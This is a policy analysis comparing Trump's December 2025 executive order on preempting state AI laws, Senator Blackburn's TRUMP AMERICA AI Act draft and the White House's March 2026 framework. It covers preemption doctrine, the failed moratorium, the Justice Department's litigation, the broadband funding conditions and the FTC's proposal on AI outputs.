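# The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft, the White House AI framework and the December 2025 executive order compared

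## The three documents and the legal terms needed to compare them

Congress and the fifty US states can both regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2025 federal and state politicians have fought over who should. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for one national standard in place of conflicting state laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, on 18 March 2026, and the White House published its recommendations to Congress two days later. Blackburn and the White House both present their text as the answer to the order, but they disagree about which state laws to override, who should pay when an AI system causes harm, what companies owe to children, and how much power to leave with state attorneys general, the chief legal officers who can sue companies on behalf of a state's residents.

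### The order, the draft and the framework

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Executive Order 14365, requires federal departments and agencies to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, list the "onerous" ones and meet several other deadlines. They must act "consistent with applicable law", so the order adds nothing to the powers Congress has given them. The order binds nobody outside the executive branch, so a company with customers in Colorado had the same legal duties after it was signed on 11 December as before.

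The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a draft bill of 291 pages in 17 titles, on subjects from chatbots to the electricity costs of data centres. Its first page carries the usual formula that Mrs. Blackburn "introduced the following bill", but the spaces for the bill number and the committee are blank. Roll Call reported in *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* that she had not introduced it, and several committees could claim jurisdiction over parts of it. The name is an acronym of the formal title, which begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*. Blackburn had published an outline in December 2025, before any bill text existed. In April 2026 her office was still gathering endorsements for a "discussion draft", including one from the Authors Guild, according to *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. To become law, the draft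 would have to be formally introduced, passed by both chambers and signed by the president. Most of it would take effect 180 days after enactment. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), expected revisions before then, possibly large ones.

The framework is the least detailed of the three documents. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out seven chapters of recommendations in four pages, and nearly every recommendation begins "Congress should". It was prepared under section 8 of the order, in which Trump told two advisers to draft a proposal for legislation. It has no legal force, so Congress can ignore it, and the law firm Latham & Watkins calls it a "wish list". It matters because a bill that follows it would probably have the president's support. The White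 House wants such a bill by the end of 2026, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026).

The difference in form complicates any comparison. Blackburn's draft has to define a chatbot and specify who may sue, in which court and for what, while the White House framework can leave those questions open. When the framework omits a subject that the draft covers at length, the White House may oppose the provision, or it may not have taken a position in a four-page paper.

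### How federal law overrides state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, distinguishes cases where Congress expressly displaces state law from cases where courts infer that it meant to.

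Under conflict preemption, a state law gives way when it conflicts with federal law, even if Congress never mentioned the states. Suppose Congress requires employers to pay at least $10 an hour, and a state then forbids them to pay more than $8 for a certain job. No employer could obey both laws, so the state law would give way. Courts also find a conflict where a company could obey both laws but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

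Now suppose the state wants a minimum of $15. An employer can satisfy both laws by paying $15, so whether the state may require that depends on what Congress wrote. If the federal statute forbids states to set any minimum other than $10, that is express preemption, and the federal figure is a ceiling that states may not exceed. If the statute lets states go higher, the federal figure is a floor. The real federal minimum wage is a floor because the statute contains a savings clause, a provision stating which other laws a statute leaves in force. Under that clause, reproduced by Justia in *Relation to other laws* (2024), an employer who meets the federal minimum must still pay a higher state or local one. The Department of Labor quotes a federal appeals court describing the purpose as "a national floor under which wage protections cannot drop".

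Courts also sometimes conclude that Congress left the states no room to regulate a subject, because federal regulation of it is so thorough or the federal interest in it so dominant. This is called field preemption. Adkins and colleagues give nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals as examples.

A savings clause can protect less than it seems to. The federal car-safety statute bars states from enforcing safety standards that differ from the federal ones. It also has a savings clause, under which a manufacturer that meets the federal standards can still be liable under common law, the law judges develop case by case, which includes most negligence claims. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court relied partly on that clause to hold that Congress had not expressly preempted common-law claims against the carmaker. But it also held that federal law preempted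 those claims by implication.

Under the draft's own savings clause, section 1701, nothing in the Act would preempt "any generally applicable law", including common law. That phrase ordinarily means a law that covers conduct whether or not AI is involved, such as the law of fraud or negligence. The clause is worded more firmly than the one in *Geier* because it rules out preemption outright instead of only denying companies a defence. According to Adkins and colleagues, courts have tended to enforce such clauses as written. Lawyers can still dispute which laws count as generally applicable. The White House uses a similar phrase in its framework, but only to recommend what a future statute should not preempt.

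All of these are tools for Congress. *Executive Order on AI*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that a president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, because an order is an instruction to the executive branch and a statute needs Congress. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, made the same point when Trump announced the order. In a post quoted by WBHM in *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, he wrote that an order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", though Congress in theory could. However, federal regulations can also preempt state law when an agency issues them under powers that Congress has granted, which helps explain why Trump directed two regulators to look for grounds for preemption in the statutes they already administer. He asked for legislation to do anything broader.

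### Why the states got there first

Congress has passed no general AI statute. Its main AI law by mid-2025 was the Take It Down Act, which covers sexually explicit deepfakes. According to the Platte Institute's *Research Note* on the order, all fifty states had considered AI bills within two years and 38 had enacted some. Counts of state AI laws vary with what they include. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number in force in July 2025 at nearly 100, with nearly 1,000 more under consideration. The consumer group Public Citizen found at least 200 that a federal ban would have blocked, including rules for self-driving cars, as Bloomberg Law reported in *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Colorado has a broad law against discrimination by algorithms, California has several narrower statutes, and Utah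 has one on consumer protection.

AI companies and their allies object that a firm selling nationwide must keep track of all of this at once, and that this is hardest for start-ups. They first proposed a moratorium that would stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives included one in its version of the 2025 budget bill. The Senate turned the ban into a funding condition, under which states that regulated AI would have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the wording put $42 billion in broadband grants at risk.

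Blackburn was one of four Republican senators who openly opposed the provision from the start. She then negotiated a milder version with its sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the committee. This version would have paused state AI laws for five years, with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. She abandoned the deal in less than a day, as Caitlin Andrews recounts in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted to keep the moratorium. Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium three days later.

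Proskauer treats that vote as the best evidence that sweeping preemption would be hard to pass. It is good evidence, but the margin exaggerates the difficulty, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision once the deal had collapsed. The small number of Republican defections needed to defeat it is more telling. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), a handful was enough because Republicans had a slim majority and every Democrat was opposed. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, the Senate Commerce Committee account from Cantwell's side, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

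The second attempt came that autumn. In November Trump urged Congress to pass a federal standard, either as a separate bill or as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as one it has to pass. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, led a late push to include it in the defence bill, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Negotiators published the bill's text that weekend without it. The next morning, StateScoop reported, Trump announced an executive order to create "one rulebook", and he signed it that Thursday.

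### Blackburn's objection to "AI amnesty"

The senator who helped to defeat the moratorium later wrote a bill for a single federal rulebook. Explaining her position on the Senate floor in July 2025, she said, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," and named bills on online privacy and digital replicas that Congress had not passed. She said the states had passed such laws.

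On this view, the moratorium was flawed because it would have removed state protections without replacing them. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which announced the draft, calls this "AI amnesty". It does not define the term but contrasts it with "federal standards and protections". So Blackburn can accept federal law overriding state law if the federal law also protects people. Her short-lived deal with Cruz suggests that she would have settled for exceptions covering the subjects she cares about most.

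TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, argued that a moratorium would help Congress build a national framework, while Cantwell thought that defeating it would. If Congress cannot legislate on new technology, as Blackburn suggested in her speech, then her position that federal protections must come first would leave the states in charge indefinitely and companies with the patchwork of laws they complain about. In the draft, she tries to avoid this problem by supplying the protections herself.

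Blackburn also credits Trump with having rejected amnesty, which overstates his opposition to it. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the five-year pause "a terrific agreement", and the order lets federal lawyers challenge state laws before Congress enacts a replacement. Her release does not mention that part of the order.

| | The order | The draft | The framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 December 2025 | 18 March 2026 | 20 March 2026 |
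| Author | President Trump | Senator Blackburn | The White House |
| Length | 3 pages in the Federal Register | 291 pages | 4 pages |
| Legal force | Binds federal agencies, within existing law | None unless Congress enacts it | None; advice only |
| Addressee | Federal departments and agencies | Congress | Congress |

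## What the December 2025 executive order does

Trump opens the order by arguing against state AI laws and stating a national policy in one sentence. He then assigns tasks to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and two regulators (sections 3 to 7), and asks two advisers for a proposal to Congress (section 8). A year later, the Justice Department had only joined one lawsuit against a state AI law and backed another. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had published a proposal almost four months late. There was no sign of the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws, on which much of the rest of the order depends.

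| Section | Who must act | Task | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | In place since 9 January |
| 4 | Commerce Secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed; no sign of a list |
| 5 | Commerce Department | Bar the listed states from leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed; no sign of the rules |
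| 6 | Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list |
| 7 | FTC | Explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs | 11 March 2026 | Proposal in July; no sign of a final version |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Recommend legislation | None | Framework of 20 March 2026 |

### Trump's complaints about state laws

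Trump's first complaint in the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) is that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", an objection AI companies also make. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to a count by the tracking firm Multistate.ai reported by S&P Global. The count doesn't show how often two of those laws impose different requirements on the same company, and such differences are a large part of what makes a patchwork expensive.

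He also writes that state laws increasingly make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. The only law he names is Colorado's 2024 ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he thinks "may even force AI models to produce false results". Suppose a bank's model accurately predicts who will repay a loan, but rejects more applicants from one racial group than from another. If the developer adjusts the model to narrow the gap, its predictions may become less accurate, which is what Trump means by a false result. Supporters of such laws would answer that old lending data can carry past discrimination into the predictions, so the unadjusted model may be the inaccurate one. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026), the Colorado law required developers of "high-risk" systems, in fields such as employment and housing, to disclose information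 and reduce risks. It did not dictate a model's answers, so whether Trump is right depends on how companies would have chosen to comply.

Trump's last complaint is that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. A developer normally sells the same model nationwide, so a rule in one large state can change the product for everyone. California, the obvious example, has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

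In section 2, Trump declares a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". That policy is the standard for judging state laws in the task force's work, the Commerce list and the proposal to Congress. It is a poor test because nearly any legal duty burdens a company a little, so in practice federal officials decide which laws conflict with it.

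### The Justice Department's task force

Under section 3, the attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy. Pam Bondi set it up a day early, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). But a court will not strike down a state law just because it conflicts with a president's policy, so the task force needs a legal ground. The order suggests two such grounds and adds a catch-all for laws that are "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment".

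One argument the order suggests is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not unduly interfere with that commerce even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, works best against states that favour their own businesses, and most state AI laws apply the same rules to a developer wherever it is based. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers who had to change their barns were in other states. Trump's objection to state AI laws is close to the argument the Court rejected in that case, that a state law is invalid merely because it affects conduct elsewhere.

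After the pork case, a challenger can still argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The cost of adapting one national model to many states might support that argument. Judges would then have to weigh that cost against a benefit such as less discrimination in hiring, and three of the justices in the pork case doubted that courts can make such comparisons.

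Trump also suggests that existing federal regulations preempt some state laws. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so there are few federal regulations for a state law to conflict with. Sections 6 and 7 seem intended to create some.

The Justice Department relied on neither suggestion when it first went to court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over its algorithmic discrimination law, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI had argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression. The Justice Department (2026) argued instead that Colorado had violated the Equal Protection Clause. It said that a state makes companies discriminate by race and sex when it requires them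 to prevent even unintended differences between groups. It also challenged the law's exemption for algorithms designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

The attack on the exemption seems the stronger half of the argument, given the Supreme Court's recent hostility to racial preferences. The other half, if accepted, would affect far more than AI, because federal employment law has for decades made employers liable for practices with unintended unequal effects. The Supreme Court has never held that unconstitutional. The choice of argument may have been partly practical, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join private equal protection lawsuits.

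No court appears to have ruled on it. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court paused enforcement of Colorado's law while the state's legislators took up a bill that dropped the mandatory bias audits and moved the start date to January 2027. By July the state had replaced the original law. The administration got a good part of what it wanted without winning a case, but Colorado had already postponed the law once in 2025, before the order, so the lawsuit was probably not the only cause.

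In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the use of AI to generate fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, a brief in which the federal government comments on a case without joining it, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The filing fits poorly with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children, which the Associated Press described in a June report carried by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The same report found no sign that the administration had gone to court against a state's AI law. That overlooked the Colorado case, but the department still does not seem to have filed its own lawsuit.

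A newer Justice Department group with a different job would coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, Dille (2026) reported in November in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### The missing Commerce list

Section 4 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws, naming the "onerous" ones and any that the task force should challenge. The evaluation must at least cover laws that require models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing companies to disclose information. It may also name state laws that promote innovation.

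The concern about forced disclosure has some support in case law. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate certain kinds of content. Courts more readily accept rules that require a business to state plain facts about its product, and much of what states require AI developers to disclose is arguably of that kind.

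The Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws would trigger other parts of the order. The funding condition in section 5 applies to states whose laws are on the list, and the deadline in section 6 runs from the day Commerce publishes it. The list would not change anyone's legal duties, because the Commerce Secretary has no power to strike down a state law and "onerous" is not a legal category. The order does not require the task force to wait for the list before suing, though Baker Botts said one reason the task force filed no suits at first was that the list was expected to come first.

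Commerce missed the 11 March deadline and had still published nothing by 24 April, when Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described the assignments as tough and the timeline as tight, since agencies had to invent policies that would survive in court. In September, Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* still treated which states had "onerous" laws as a matter for future guidance.

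### Broadband money as leverage

The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021, has $42.45 billion for bringing fast internet to places without it. In June 2025 the Trump administration changed the rules to favour the cheapest technology, which helped leave about half the money left over. Broadband Breakfast put this remainder at $21 billion, while Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026) estimated $22.5 billion. The Stateside paper explained that, under the original guidance, such "non-deployment" funds were meant for things like workforce training and helping people get online.

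Section 5 makes states with listed laws ineligible for these BEAD funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". That qualification may leave the rule with little effect. The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly and they relate to the purpose of the grant. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold a small share of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but Congress had written that condition into the statute. The BEAD statute contains no condition about AI laws, and the Senate struck a similar condition from the budget bill five months before Trump signed the order.

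The government can reply that the statute gives the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, some discretion over the leftover money. Trump also told NTIA to explain how a "fragmented" set of state AI laws threatens the programme, presumably to link the condition to the grant's purpose. That link looks weak, because a state's rules on hiring algorithms have little to do with whether rural homes get broadband.

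It is not obvious that the administration can treat the leftover BEAD money as a bonus and withhold it. In December 2025, 164 state legislators wrote to Commerce that non-deployment spending was "central to BEAD's mission", according to Community Networks' *BEAD 'Non-Deployment' Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays*.

Five days before the deadline, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, postponed the notice to review the comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). In June, members of Congress complained in a letter that states still lacked "basic guidance" (Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2026), and Roth told a House subcommittee to expect it "this summer". The notice NTIA published on 3 September covered only another round of network building and left all other uses to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal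 broadband grants*, 2026). The next day, the agency indicated that guidance on those other uses was not coming soon (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). Six senators, including two Republicans, were still pressing for it on 30 September (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026), and nothing seems to have followed by December.

No state appears to have lost broadband money over an AI law. States without AI laws are waiting for the same guidance as states with them, so the delay doesn't single out states that have passed such laws.

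Section 5 also covers other discretionary grants, which agencies award by choice instead of by a fixed formula. Agencies must consider whether they can require states not to pass conflicting AI laws, or to promise not to enforce them while the grant lasts. The order sets no deadline for this review. In June the Associated Press found no indication that the administration had withheld any money.

### The communications regulator

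Section 6 requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to set a national rule for what developers report and disclose about their AI models. The FCC regulates telephone networks, broadcasting and other communications. The rule would override conflicting state rules. The chairman, Brendan Carr, has 90 days from publication of the Commerce list to open the proceeding, so he has no deadline unless that list is published. Carr welcomed the assignment the day after Trump signed the order, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* (2025).

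The FCC may lack the authority to preempt state AI disclosure laws. An agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it power over the subject, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). Congress gave the FCC power over communication by wire and radio. People reach AI models over the internet, but the models are software, and it is hard to see where the statute lets the FCC tell developers what to disclose about them. In a similar case in 2019, a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's attempt to bar states from passing their own net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. The court reasoned that the FCC had given up its own power to impose such rules, so it could not forbid states from imposing them.

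### The trade regulator and "truthful outputs"

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the FTC enforces that ban. Section 7 of the order gave the agency 90 days to issue a statement explaining when the ban overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In April, an FTC spokesman told Axios that the statement would come out "very soon". The FTC (2026) published a proposed version in July, on a 2–0 vote, and took comments until the end of the month.

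The FTC argues that AI companies have led people to believe that their systems try to give accurate answers, so a company deceives its customers if it steers answers towards an undisclosed goal. A state law requiring the deception does not excuse it. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC as saying that such a law "obviously conflicts" with the federal ban, and so the state law must give way. The argument does not cover errors caused by technical limits, such as invented facts, unless the company has misrepresented how often they happen.

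However, a company can disclose what it is doing. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC accepts truthful disclosure as a way to avoid liability if it is prominent enough to change what customers expect, which a line in the terms of service would not be. A lender's AI supplier could presumably follow a state discrimination law, tell its customers clearly how this affects the model, and comply with both governments. If so, the state law would not conflict with federal law and would not be preempted. The paper also suggests that the FTC could respond that such laws obstruct the purpose of the federal ban on deception by pushing developers into adjustments that are hard to disclose fully. That would be a much looser kind of conflict, and the FTC would have to show that Congress meant a general ban on deception to displace state discrimination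 laws.

EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone. It also objected on constitutional grounds that the FTC would judge which AI answers are accurate enough, and that a vague standard would help officials informally pressure companies to change what their models produce. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is only policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

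Even a final policy statement would not bind a court. The FTC would use it to tell companies how it reads the statute, but since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency.

The FTC's main target was Colorado's law, which *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described as "already repealed". According to Arnold & Porter, the commission thinks the replacement law raises similar concerns because it may still make AI companies liable when their customers use a product to discriminate.

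### The recommendation to Congress

In section 8, Trump tells his special adviser for AI and crypto and his science adviser to "jointly prepare a legislative recommendation". It must establish "a uniform Federal policy framework for AI that preempts State AI laws" in conflict with the order's policy. Subsection (b) then limits what they may ask for. The recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on these topics:

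- "child safety protections"
- "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms"
- "State government procurement and use of AI"
- "other topics as shall be determined"

The exemptions are open to interpretation. The child-safety exemption covers only "otherwise lawful" laws, so it does not protect a law that is invalid for some other reason, such as a breach of the First Amendment. The infrastructure exemption has an exception under which the advisers could still propose overriding state permitting rules as part of a general reform. Trump does not say who determines the "other topics". The White House read some of the exemptions narrowly in its March framework.

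The list in section 8 limits only what the advisers may recommend. It does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, the Commerce Secretary from calling one onerous, or Congress from preempting any of the laws on the list. The order is equally vague about what the recommendation must include. In section 1 Trump writes that the national framework should also protect children, copyrights and communities and prevent censorship, but he does not explain how.

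### How the states responded

States continued to legislate after the order. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that by June 2026 state lawmakers, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on the most advanced AI models later in December 2025. Like an earlier California law, it requires large developers to have safety protocols against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack.

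The Illinois legislature went further, voting almost unanimously for a bill that also makes developers hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own policies. Asked about Trump's threat, the sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The bill was on the governor's desk in June, and by October AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted Illinois with California and New York as states that had enacted such laws. Each state borrowed heavily from the ones before it, which is some evidence against the complaint about a patchwork. A growing number of states, under both parties, have also restricted how chatbots may interact with people, especially children.

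States retreated from broader regulation, above all from holding developers responsible for bias, as Colorado's replacement law shows. The Associated Press attributes this partly to governors who had vetoed or derailed earlier bills as too hard on the industry. Direct pressure may have mattered too. Axios reported in April that the White House was calling legislators in Republican-led states to seek changes to AI bills it disliked. Those calls didn't depend on a legal argument for preemption, and they may have had more effect than the agencies' unfinished work.

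The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, reported in early December that state regulation of AI had expanded during 2026 with bipartisan interest (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). State officials also wanted federal action. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*).

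## How the draft and the framework grew out of the order

In the opening section of the order, Trump called for a national AI framework under which "children are protected, censorship is prevented, copyrights are respected, and communities are safeguarded". Most of the protections in Blackburn's draft and in the White House framework come from that sentence. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) points out that both the sentence and the list of state laws that the White House's recommendation must leave alone were missing from a version that leaked on 20 November 2025, three weeks before Trump signed the final text.

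### The "4 Cs"

Mike Davis, a conservative activist who runs the Article III Project, probably influenced the sentence. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) credits him with coining the "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. Davis wanted technology companies to accept federal rules on all four in return for preemption. "If they want federal preemption, they have to deal with those issues," he told Steve Bannon's podcast, according to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*. He said the companies had conceded the point and that he was in talks with David Sacks and others on Trump's AI team. This is Davis's own account of his influence, and Trump might have included child protection anyway, since governors and senators of both parties were also pressing for it.

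Trump's four subjects also all begin with C, but he wrote "censorship" and "copyrights" where Davis has "conservatives" and "creators". Eight days after the order, Blackburn adopted Davis's list in her office's release *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which Davis and Bannon endorsed her plan.

The change of wording matters because Davis named people to protect, while Trump left open who is doing wrong. In the framework, the White House treats censorship as something governments do and recommends that Congress stop federal officials from pressuring AI companies to alter content for partisan reasons. Blackburn is more worried about the companies and would have outside auditors check their systems for political discrimination. On copyright, the White House believes that training AI on copyrighted works is lawful but wants the courts to settle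 the matter. Blackburn would have Congress declare that unlicensed training is not "fair use", the exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office sorts the draft's provisions into loose categories. "Protecting Children" includes a right to sue AI developers over defective products and the repeal of Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most civil liability for what their users post. Both measures would affect adults as much as children. "Communities" covers electricity bills, reports on job losses and tests of whether advanced AI could escape human control. A fifth heading, on innovation, covers the research programmes.

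The framework follows the order more closely than the draft does. Of the seven chapters listed in Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026), only the one on education and the workforce has no counterpart in the order. Four deal with children, communities, creators' rights and censorship. The chapter on innovation and "American AI dominance" takes up the policy in section 2 of the order, and the last chapter covers preemption.

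CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that protecting children had not been a core part of Trump's AI strategy. It suggests that the White House was either acknowledging a popular cause or trying to make preemption easier to accept. The wording of the order fits the second explanation a little better. The order first says that the federal framework "must forbid" conflicting state laws, then that it "should also ensure" protections for children and copyrights. Trump thus treated preemption as the requirement and the protections as additions to it. Blackburn's bill gives the protections far more prominence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) calls the bill "maximalist" and contrasts it with the "minimally burdensome" standard Trump had asked for.

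### A White House recommendation and a senator's bill

The framework is the recommendation that section 8 of the order required from Sacks and the science adviser Michael Kratsios. Five days after Trump signed the order, Sacks described it as "more of a roadmap to the preemption" in The Hugh Hewitt Show's *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025). He said it set out principles that the administration wanted in a bill from Congress.

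Section 8 of the order gives no senator a role. Blackburn says that her draft would "codify" the order, which normally means writing it into statute, but none of the 17 titles, as her office summarises them, would enact the order's litigation task force, its list of "onerous" state laws or its condition on broadband money. She is instead answering Trump's request for a federal law. The draft would codify a different Trump order, from July 2025, which tells federal agencies to buy only politically neutral AI models.

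Section 8's limits do not apply to Blackburn because she was not writing under it. Duball argues in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* that the draft "runs counter" to the order, because Trump had indicated that the coming recommendation would not preempt state child-safety laws. But Blackburn's main child-safety titles let states go further than federal law, so the draft would mostly comply even if that restriction applied.

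It is unclear how far the White House was involved in Blackburn's draft. On the day she released it, she told a Senate hearing that "the president asked me to take a shot at drafting this", as a guideline for starting the discussion. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* cites a person familiar with the talks, who said that she had been working on the draft with the White House and that her office had sent Ted Cruz a copy before the release. When Roll Call asked the White House about the draft, a spokesperson did not address it directly and spoke of "productive conversations with legislators".

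Blackburn wasn't the only person drafting legislation. PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'* (2026) noted reports from days earlier that the White House and Republican leaders in Congress were working on their own. Latham & Watkins calls the release of the two March documents "coordinated", but offers no evidence beyond the dates. The White House probably hadn't approved her text, since it contradicted her on fair use two days later. More likely, Trump or his staff encouraged her to write something without promising to support it.

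### What changed between December and March

Blackburn's December outline, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, had 26 sections. Some of the changes she made over the next three months brought the plan closer to Trump's positions. She added the July 2025 order on politically neutral AI and the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which the heads of large AI and data-centre companies had promised Trump earlier in March to cover the cost of all the power their data centres need, according to MeriTalk. She replaced her proposed Federal AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the administration's existing office for testing models. Under the outline, audits of high-risk systems would have checked for discrimination on any protected characteristic, "including political affiliation". Under the draft, they would check for political and viewpoint discrimination,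 which is in line with Trump's objections to state laws against algorithmic bias.

The draft would repeal all of Section 230 two years after enactment, which goes well beyond her earlier outline. The outline would have removed a platform's immunity only if the platform purposely facilitated or solicited content that broke federal criminal law. Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, thought even this would matter in practice, because platforms could no longer get such lawsuits dismissed quickly and would have to fight over what "facilitate" means. Lennett reports that senators of both parties seemed hesitant about full repeal at the hearing that day.

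The most important omission from the March version of the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* is the outline's Section 4, which covered frontier AI (the most advanced models). It would have required large developers to write plans for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In exchange, it would have preempted state laws on the same subject, such as California's.

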